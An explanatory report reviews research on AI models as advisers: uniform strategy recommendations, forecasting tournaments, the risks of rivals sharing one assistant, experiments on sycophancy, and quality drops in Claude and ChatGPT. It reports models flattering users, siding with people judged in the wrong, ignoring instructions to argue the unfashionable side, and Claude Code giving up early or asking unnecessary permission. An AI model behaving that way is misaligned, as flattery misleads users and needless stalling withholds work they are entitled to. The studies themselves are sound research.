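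Romasanta and colleagues also varied the type of company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the question, for example by asking for pros and cons. Neither made much difference, and even detailed descriptions of the company reduced the models' preferences only modestly. When the models didn't have to choose one option, they often recommended both. That can be bad advice too, since a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may fail at both.

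*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* describes a small pilot replication that found a much larger effect of context. Details of a specific organisation made GPT-4o completely reverse its recommendation. The pilot's 240 runs covered two models, four of the tensions and three versions of the prompt, probably with only ten runs of each combination, so it can't overturn the larger study. But it suggests that the effect of context depends on which details the user supplies and which model answers.

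The pilot also casts doubt on the common remedy of asking the model to argue for the less fashionable option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow such instructions 75% of the time, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. A manager who asked Claude for the best case for aggressive competition could have received another case for collaboration.

The order of the options can also skew answers to forced choices. In tests covered by Columbia Business School, ChatGPT and Llama chose the first option 63% of the time. This preference is too weak to explain nearly unanimous answers, but it could exaggerate them unless researchers swap the order of the options. The effect almost disappeared when the Columbia researchers combined answers to several randomised versions of a prompt.

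### Why a uniform answer may still be right

Romasanta and colleagues, according to Rogelberg, expected a model to vary its answers if it used the details of each situation. But it should do so only if those details are good reasons to choose differently. Suppose that 80 of every 100 companies would do better with differentiation and 20 with low cost, and that nothing in their questions shows which companies are in which group. A model that always recommends differentiation is right for 80 companies. If it instead varied its answers, recommending differentiation to 80 companies chosen at random and low cost to the other 20, it would be right for only about 68 (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20).

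If the descriptions do reveal which 20 companies need low costs, a model that always recommends differentiation gives those 20 bad advice that a better adviser would have avoided. So the strongest evidence against the models would come from cases in which the description clearly supports the option they rarely recommend. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary mentions one kind of case, in which the models favour long-term strategies even though short-term measures may be critical for survival. A ten-year plan is of little use to a company that can't pay its staff next month, so the models' tendency to favour long-term strategies would distort their advice to that company.

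Another way to test for bias is to ask questions that have factual answers. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models favour AI when people ask what to study, which job to pursue or where to invest. It also tests salary estimates for AI jobs and matched jobs in other fields, and includes a controlled comparison that changes only the job title. A recommendation to work in AI may be good advice even if the model is biased, but an inflated salary estimate is an error that could mislead someone choosing a degree.

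Researchers can also let a model run a simulated company and score the results. Allen and McDonald (2026) did this with 34 models in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, using a business-school exercise called Back Bay Battery. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of initial revenue, and an emerging one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the emerging technology's final revenue. The researchers compared the models with 249 MBA students who had played the same simulation.

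OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, scored highest, and several other models from that period also beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which are newer, scored below both the earlier models and the students. The newer models put too much into the established business and too little into future growth.

This is nearly the opposite of what the models chose in the forced-choice test, where they favoured the long term and ChatGPT leaned towards exploring new opportunities. A model's answers to general questions about strategy are evidently a poor guide to how it will allocate a budget.

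Allen and McDonald's ranking depends partly on how the score weighs profit against growth. The newer models did earn high profits, and a company short of cash might reasonably prefer their approach. The ranking also comes from only one simulation, which was designed to teach students about emerging technologies and may reward investing in them more than real markets do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an upgrade improves every kind of advice, since a manager whose provider replaced o3-mini with GPT-5 would have had a worse model for this task, even though it was better for most purposes.

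### Three hundred managers and one share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested how consulting ChatGPT affects managers' own forecasts. They showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. They then randomly assigned participants either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to talk in small groups without it. Afterwards, everyone made a new forecast.

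In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the people who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This is a crude sign, because someone may copy a figure with decimals from a chatbot without being sure of it.

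The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's share price moved that month. The two groups started with similar expectations, so their average revised forecasts were about $7.31 apart. If the price had ended more than about $1.46 above the average original forecast, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer to the actual price. Nvidia's shares often move by more than that in a day. Three hundred people forecasting one share over one month provide plenty of evidence about how people change their forecasts, but very little about which group's changes are usually more accurate.

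The experiment also had no group that revised its forecasts without consulting anyone, so it can't show how much people would have changed their forecasts after thinking again on their own. Peer groups also have a statistical advantage, because they can average several opinions, while a manager who asks ChatGPT once gets only one more. If three people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about 42% smaller than that of each person alone.

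Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the ChatGPT group's optimism, including that the model extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise and that people deferred to its detailed answers. They didn't test these explanations separately. The version of ChatGPT in the study had no live market data, which current assistants can often look up.

Other research supports the explanation based on past returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* summarises a talk by Clifton Green, a finance professor at Emory University, whose team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models ranked shares by expected return, they relied heavily on recent returns, even though real returns in the same setting tended to reverse. They also did this with simulated returns, so recall of real companies' results doesn't fully explain the pattern. Telling the models to reason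 step by step, use a statistical model or beware of this bias removed at most a third of the effect.

The models were also too optimistic on average. For 500 randomly selected shares from the past century, they forecast a return of about 2% for the next month, while the actual average was 1.12%. This makes it less likely that the ChatGPT group's optimism was peculiar to Nvidia, although people make similar mistakes without AI. Over a year, monthly returns of 2% would turn $10,000 into about $12,700, while returns of 1.12% would turn it into about $11,400, so someone who planned their spending around the higher figure would have less money than they expected.

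### How well models forecast

Models have done much better at predicting which new products will attract money. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament based on 30 American technology ventures raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. The ventures launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers collected all the forecasts before fundraising ended, so no model could have known the results. They compared the models with 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBA training.

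The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* found that the leading models were significantly more accurate than people at picking the more successful of two ventures. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. The best human results were right three times in five, only slightly better than guessing. The models completed 870 comparisons, exactly enough to judge every pair of ventures in both orders, so a preference for the first option probably didn't distort the rankings.

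Kickstarter fundraising results may be easier to predict than Nvidia's share price. A venture's page shows the product, the price and the team, and a model that has learned what attracts backers can use this information. Nvidia's share price already reflects what thousands of professional investors know, so a general assistant has little to add. Someone who has seen an assistant make good predictions about products has no reason to trust it as much on shares.

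The tournament tested models on their own, and people who use a model may benefit less than its results suggest. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of business strategy watched pitches from two start-ups and predicted which would be more successful. With no time limit, 66% of people with AI chose correctly, compared with 62% of those without it. With a time limit, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

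That doesn't show that AI was useless. Across the two time conditions, 58% of people chose correctly without AI and 65% with it, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. The experiment also shares the main weakness of the Nvidia study, because everyone judged the same two start-ups. If the other start-up had succeeded, AI would have appeared to make people's choices slightly worse.

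People with AI reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the lists of pros and cons they had written. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, found that AI help increased the number of strategic alternatives people produced. This is useful to a manager who has overlooked an option, but someone still has to choose among the alternatives.

The way people ask also affects the advice they get. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had AI models judge two sets of 60 business models. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble those of human experts. A manager who asks several times, with the options in a different order each time, would probably get a more dependable answer than one who asks once, though repetition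 can't remove a bias that appears every time.

The best models of 2025 could therefore beat ordinary managers at some business forecasts, but there is weaker evidence that they improve people's own forecasts. Newer models may well be better at both, though Allen and McDonald's results are a good reason to test this rather than assume it.

### When rivals get the same advice

Advice that is good for one company can be bad if its rivals follow it too. Suppose a town has ten bakeries. Five sell premium bread and split total profits of 600,000 a year equally, so each makes 120,000. The other five sell cheap bread and split 400,000 equally, so each makes 80,000.

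The owner of a cheap bakery asks an assistant what to do, and it recommends going premium. If only this owner switches, six bakeries share the premium profits and each makes 100,000, so the advice is worth 20,000 a year. But the other four owners of cheap bakeries may ask the same question and get the same answer.

| Bakeries that switch | Profit of each premium bakery | Profit of each cheap bakery |
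|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| One | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Three | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| All five | 60,000 | – |

If all five switch, each makes 20,000 less than before. The original premium bakeries lose 60,000 each, although they never asked for advice, and nobody in town sells cheap bread. Yet a reviewer who scored each answer separately, using the market as it stood when the owner asked, would mark all five correct.

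Predictable advice is a particular problem when a rival wants to copy you. For example, a company choosing between two markets might earn 10 million if its larger rival chooses the other market and nothing if the rival chooses the same one. If the company always follows the assistant, the rival can ask the same assistant and match the choice. Tossing a coin would earn the company 5 million on average, whatever the rival did. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models are bad at deliberately randomizing in this way and tend to keep giving one answer, which a well-informed opponent can exploit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right mix when users asked them to write code that made the random choice, so a manager who knows about the problem can easily avoid it.

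Companies that don't compete with each other can still suffer from shared mistakes. Suppose a bank lends to 100 firms, each of which asks for advice on a similar decision, and any firm that gets the wrong answer fails to repay. The bank can survive 40 failures. If the firms use separate advisers who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, about ten firms fail and the bank is practically never in danger. If they all get the same answer from one assistant that is also right 90% of the time, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 firms fail and the bank collapses.

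Weaker advice makes this worse. If accuracy falls to 70%, the bank's chance of collapse is about 1% when borrowers are advised separately and 30% when they share an assistant. A user deciding whether the weakened assistant is still better than nothing would have no reason to consider the effect on the bank.

Both examples are exaggerated, because real users differ in what they ask and how closely they follow the answer. An assistant that leans towards each user's existing view will also give different advice to users who disagree with each other. Managers copied each other long before AI, since they read the same business books and hired the same consulting firms. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Uniform AI advice does harm only to the extent that it makes companies more alike than this copying already did.

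Nobody has measured that amount, and the start-up experiment offers some evidence in the other direction. People who used AI gave reasons that were less typical of the group than those of people who worked alone. This is probably partly because their lists covered more topics, and longer lists have more room to differ. Their decisions were no more varied, since 65% picked the same start-up, compared with 58% of the people without AI.

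Switching to another provider may not help much either. The seven models that Romasanta and colleagues tested usually favoured the same strategies, so a baker who got a second opinion from a different assistant could easily mistake a shared bias for independent confirmation. She would benefit more from advice that depends on facts her rivals don't share, such as her costs, her lease and what her regular customers buy. A cheaper model that made less use of those details would give more bakers the same answer, even if each answer still sounded tailored to the baker who asked.

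## Whether an assistant that agrees with its user distorts choices

Uniform advice can hurt a town's bakeries by leading them all to make the same choice. A sycophantic assistant, which flatters its users, might instead push their choices apart by making a cautious baker more cautious and a bold one bolder. Both could then end up further from a sensible choice than if they had asked nobody. This only happens if people act on the flattery, and the results of two large sets of experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do.

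### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 US adults and gave each ten choice problems, picked at random from a set of 30. In one, people divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In another, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who would receive double the amount unless it got lost on the way. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, such as the size of a tax bill.

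After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Then they either made their final choice immediately or first chatted with a model for about three minutes. The researchers randomized whether they chatted and with which version of the model. The standard version was designed to resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". In both versions, the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

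To find out whether the chats distorted choices, the researchers compared people who had started out leaning in opposite directions:

polarization = average choice of people who first leaned towards more − average choice of people who first leaned towards less

Suppose that, without a chat, people leaning towards generosity send the stranger $2.00 on average and the others send $0.50. Polarization is then $1.50. If the averages after a chat are $1.80 and $0.60, polarization has fallen to $1.20. To combine the 30 problems, the researchers expressed every choice in standard deviations.

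| | No chat | Standard model | More sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Polarization of choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The standard model was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't. Users steering the conversation could explain part of that difference, but it was already 23 percentage points in the model's replies to the suggested opening messages. Yet polarization fell by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap between the two groups, and both moved towards the middle by similar amounts.

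The more sycophantic model had no detectable effect on polarization compared with no chat. The less sycophantic model moved people towards the middle, and the added sycophancy cancelled most of that movement.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and few predicted the results. Most (82.3%) expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize choices. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that extra sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

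The figure of 0.22 is probably a little too high. Three of the problems offered only two options, and in those, random changes of mind bring the groups closer together, because someone who has picked one option can only switch to the other. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about them, the effect fell to about 0.13, which is still far too large to be chance. Polarization fell in 25 of the 30 problems, so the effect wasn't due to a few unusual ones. It rose with even marginal significance in only one, about how much people would pay for coffee, and one such result in 30 could easily be luck.

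### Why the flattery did so little damage

Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard model's useful information outweighed its flattery. Suppose a baker is leaning towards opening a second shop, and an assistant gives her three reasons to open and two reasons not to. The list is biased towards opening, but if she had already thought of all three reasons to open and neither reason against, she has learned only reasons not to.

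The best support for this account comes from the seven problems with correct answers, where people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after chatting with the standard model than without a chat. Choices converged less after conversations with a larger share of supporting arguments, and this share predicted the effect better than how flattering or agreeable the model sounded.

The results also count against other explanations. If people had noticed the flattery and reacted against it, more flattery should have brought the groups closer together, but it left them further apart. Extra thinking time can't explain much either, because chats with the more sycophantic model lasted just as long and barely changed the gap between the groups.

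The evidence is weaker for the other 23 problems, because the best choice depended on what the person wanted and choices that converge aren't necessarily better. One participant was leaning towards putting little of their $3 into a shared fund. The standard model explained that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the contributor, but also suggested contributing 40% to 50% as a compromise. The participant put in $1.61, which cost them about 97 cents compared with contributing nothing. Whether that was a good decision depends on whether the participant cared about cooperating or wanted the money, and the experiment doesn't show which.

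Conlon and Schwardmann found that people became 0.12 standard deviations more certain that their choices on these problems were right for them, and take this as a sign of better decisions. But the more sycophantic model raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations, even though it improved accuracy by, if anything, less than the standard model did. Encouragement evidently makes people more certain, as information does. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments, access to a chatbot that was often wrong also made people more confident.

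The more sycophantic model also made people surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured, though it didn't polarize their choices. Each decision in the experiment was over within minutes, so this had no further consequences. But someone choosing a pension or a career has years to reconsider, and misplaced confidence could make them less likely to do so.

The extra instruction, one sentence in the system prompt, had very different effects on the two models behind the chatbot. GPT-4o reduced polarization by 0.17 standard deviations without the instruction and by 0.12 with it. GPT-5.2, the newer model, reduced polarization by 0.26 standard deviations without the instruction. With it, that reduction disappeared and polarization increased slightly, though the increase could be chance.

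### Advice about personal conflicts

The other set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), reached a much more worrying conclusion. The researchers first tested how common sycophancy is, and found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's community to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

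The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people. Most imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

In the conversations about real conflicts, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people also wrote a message to the other person. In that message, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

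These effects on how people think about a quarrel are substantial, but the comparison is unusual. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments did not include a group that received neutral advice or a group that received none. The half-point gap in willingness to make amends could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing, that the critical one made them more willing, or both.

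Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That doesn't explain why they had no group without any chat, which would have shown where people stood before they got advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices were 0.18 standard deviations more polarized after chats with the more sycophantic of their two models than after chats with the other. Comparison with a group that had no chat showed that nearly all of this difference came from the less sycophantic model reducing polarization, rather than the more sycophantic one increasing it. Without that group, they might reasonably have warned that sycophancy drives people apart.

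A later experiment suggests that the critical chatbot may account for part of the result in *Science*. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, tested how sycophantic and neutral chatbots affected 1,099 people's views of a conflict. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the researchers measured blame and perspective-taking instead of willingness to apologise, and some people may again have read neutrality as approval.

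### Where the two studies disagree

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| What people were deciding | 30 set problems, many about money | How to see a past conflict and whether to make amends |
| How long they had held their view | A few moments | Since the conflict |
| What the researchers compared | No chat, a standard model and a very sycophantic one | A sycophantic model and one that condemned the user |
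| What they measured | Final choices, most with money at stake | Ratings and intentions just after the chat |

The two studies also use the word "sycophantic" differently. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so it represents an ordinary assistant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard model represents an ordinary assistant, and the more sycophantic version was more one-sided than any of the 54 other models they tested. The two ordinary assistants are only roughly comparable, since one team counted endorsements and the other counted arguments. Still, Cheng and colleagues in effect compared an ordinary assistant with a hostile one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant and with an extremely sycophantic one.

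Two studies appear to disagree about whether users like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic model slightly less useful and enjoyable. Both findings can be true if people prefer an ordinary assistant to a critical one but don't want one that flatters them even more.

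In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini either no special instructions or instructions to be accurate and independent, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic. People found the independent version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the version with no special instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who get uncritical approval from a source they think is neutral may be worse off than if they hadn't asked. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Of the two, only Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, so their conclusion has better support for the kinds of decision they studied. But they didn't study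 personal conflicts, and they say sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity or ego is involved.

Their own data can't settle whether moral choices are an exception. The standard model reduced polarization by only 0.07 standard deviations on problems with a moral side, such as sharing money with a stranger, and the result is compatible with effects from a reduction of about 0.21 to an increase of about 0.07. That is little evidence that moral choices follow the rule, but no good evidence that they are an exception, since the difference between moral and other problems could be due to chance.

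### Biased text and distorted choices

A reliability standard has to be based on how people's choices after reading an assistant's advice compare with what they would have chosen without it. Checking whether the text is balanced would be easier, but Conlon and Schwardmann's standard model would fail that test, even though people made smaller errors with it than without it. Balanced text can also mislead. Someone with a sudden, severe headache could get three good reasons to go to hospital and three weak reasons to wait, and decide to wait.

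Checking an assistant's text is still useful once researchers know how the text relates to users' choices. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's problems, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less convergence. If this share jumped after an update, the provider would have good reason to run a new experiment with users.

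User ratings are a poor substitute for either measure. People liked Naveed and Fain's independent version of the model least, although it was the most accurate when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 60% for the version without instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

These large differences in accuracy didn't lead to detectable differences in how often people changed their opinions on topics such as a four-day working week, or in the quality of emails they revised with the model's feedback. This is further, though fairly weak, evidence that a model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its effects on users. Each of the two experiments had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and feedback on an email complaining about the wrong headphones offers little opportunity for harmful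 flattery.

Sycophancy may do more harm when the user already has a guess and needs evidence against it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this by asking people to discover a hidden rule and comparing an ordinary chatbot with versions that confirmed or challenged their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. An entrepreneur who asks only about the strengths of a business plan similarly needs to hear about its weaknesses.

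### Long relationships and large decisions

People also have little time in a three-minute chat to argue with an assistant until it agrees. Someone attached to a plan might raise it with the assistant every evening for a month, and the model's drop in accuracy under pressure would then matter more.

In the longest of these experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had people regularly discuss personal matters, such as careers and relationships, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, while another group used no chatbot. The sycophantic group reported stronger intentions to act on the advice than the neutral group did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.5 versus 5.7 on a seven-point scale), but spent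 no less time with other people.

In a separate experiment in the same project, people who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. This suggests that sycophancy could cause harm without changing anyone's choice during the chat. Users may never tell their plan to a friend who would have spotted its flaw, or may do so only after they have acted on it, for example by signing a lease. An experiment that ends when the chat does can't detect this.

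Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 participants to discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. They varied how much information the model had about each person, not how sycophantic it was. Most of the changes over the week, including in how close people felt to the model, came from repeated use rather than personalisation. A single conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to the same assistant later.

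None of these experiments followed people through a large personal decision, such as leaving a job or a marriage. Researchers can't ethically assign people a flattering assistant for such a decision, but they could recruit people already facing one, record which way they lean, and randomly offer some of them an ordinary assistant. They would then have to wait a year or more to learn what people chose and whether they regretted it.

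## When faults and cost-saving changes weakened the answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the quality of the advice. Providers have also weakened assistants in ordinary use without renaming them, sometimes by accident and sometimes to make them faster or cheaper. Anthropic did so in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. OpenAI introduced a system that gave more ChatGPT users access to its slower reasoning models, then withdrew it from users on its cheapest plans. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from people who use AI to write software.

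### Three faults in Claude, August to September 2025

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says this made the answers worse but gives no figure for how much. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

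These percentages understate how many people got a weak answer. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Suppose 16% of requests are misrouted and each user sends ten. If the system routes each message separately, 83% of users get at least one weak answer, but on average fewer than two of their ten answers are weak. If routing is completely sticky, only 16% of users get weak answers, but all ten of their answers are weak.

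Sticky routing also made it less useful to ask Claude to reconsider an answer the user doubted, because the request would probably have gone to the same misconfigured server.

Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other affected how Claude chose its next word. A language model calculates how likely each possible word is and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that a faulty upgrade weakened some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. He thought the case notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

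Users started reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August and released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September. Anthropic described the fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began, in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page. It also credited users' detailed reports there with helping to isolate the bugs. Privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company's own tests had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

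Averages can hide this kind of fault almost completely. Suppose Claude is normally right 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.84%. A conventional statistical test would need more than half a million scored answers from before the fault, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Comparing the right and wrong servers directly would take about 60 answers from each. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and has promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

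### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

The next spring, the problems came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for developers who build their own agents) and Cowork (an agent for general tasks). The changes didn't affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude.

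On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that people on the Pro plan couldn't change the default in Cowork or the desktop app.

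Anthropic says it reversed this change on 7 April. However, according to VentureBeat, the changelog entry for that day mentions only business customers and people using API keys, so some individual subscribers may have waited longer.

The second change, introduced on 26 March, was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it did what it did. The software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, on the user's return. A bug made it delete older reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users complained that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself.

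This fault would be particularly bad for planning, because people often leave a plan and come back to it. If a baker used Cowork to choose a lease in the morning and asked about a loan after lunch, the choice of lease would still be in the conversation, but Claude's reasoning about it might be gone. The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

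On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction to be brief, with a limit of 100 words on final answers unless the task needed more. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April. The 3% drop is the only measured loss of quality in Anthropic's report, and it comes from the test that revealed the problem, so it may not be typical even of this change.

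People disagree about why Anthropic lowered the effort level. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said it did so because users complained that Claude was using too many tokens, the units of text that count towards their usage limits. Others suspected that the company was running out of computing power. On 26 March, Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours to manage demand, but it denied weakening its models for that reason. Both explanations could be partly right, because less reasoning uses less of the user's allowance and less of the provider's computing power.

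The company promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which made up for some lost use but not for any decisions people had already made based on weaker advice.

### How good the users' evidence was

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun making edits with less preparation. TechRadar reported that cases of Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from none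 in early March to about ten a day.

The timing of that rise fits the lower effort level. But Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become much shorter from February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's report. Cherny replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from view that month, which could have distorted her analysis, and that Opus 4.6 had started setting its own amount of reasoning on 9 February. Letting the model set the amount could have reduced its reasoning on some tasks. Her logs also came from ordinary work, so the tasks might have become harder.

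The most widely shared test result was much weaker evidence. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and that the model had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for weakened. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. And if BridgeMind ran its tests through the API, the tests couldn't have detected the three changes.

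On 11 April, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no evidence for users' strongest claims. The company published its report twelve days later, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Users had been right that something was wrong, although some of their evidence was poor and few of them could have identified the cause.

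### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, so users didn't have to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that most people don't know the models differ, and even those who do often can't tell which one suits their question.

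The router increased the use of reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon after the launch that the share of free users who used them had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, from 7% to 24%.

Fortune (2025) reported that the router also made mistakes, which OpenAI had to fix soon after the launch. According to The Decoder, some users suspected that it was sending expensive questions to cheaper models. From 12 August, people could choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes. ChatGPT also began to show which model had written an answer, but only when users held the pointer over the "Regenerate" button.

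On 11 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice", and the company told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source said people disliked waiting and the router had reduced the number using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning models also cost more to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to this cost, but offers no direct evidence.

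If the share of free users reaching reasoning models went back to under 1%, more than six million of every 100 million lost access to them in practice. That doesn't necessarily mean their answers got worse overall, because GPT-5.2 Instant, a new model released the same day, may have handled some questions as well as the old router had. The loss would have been greatest on difficult questions from people who didn't know to select reasoning.

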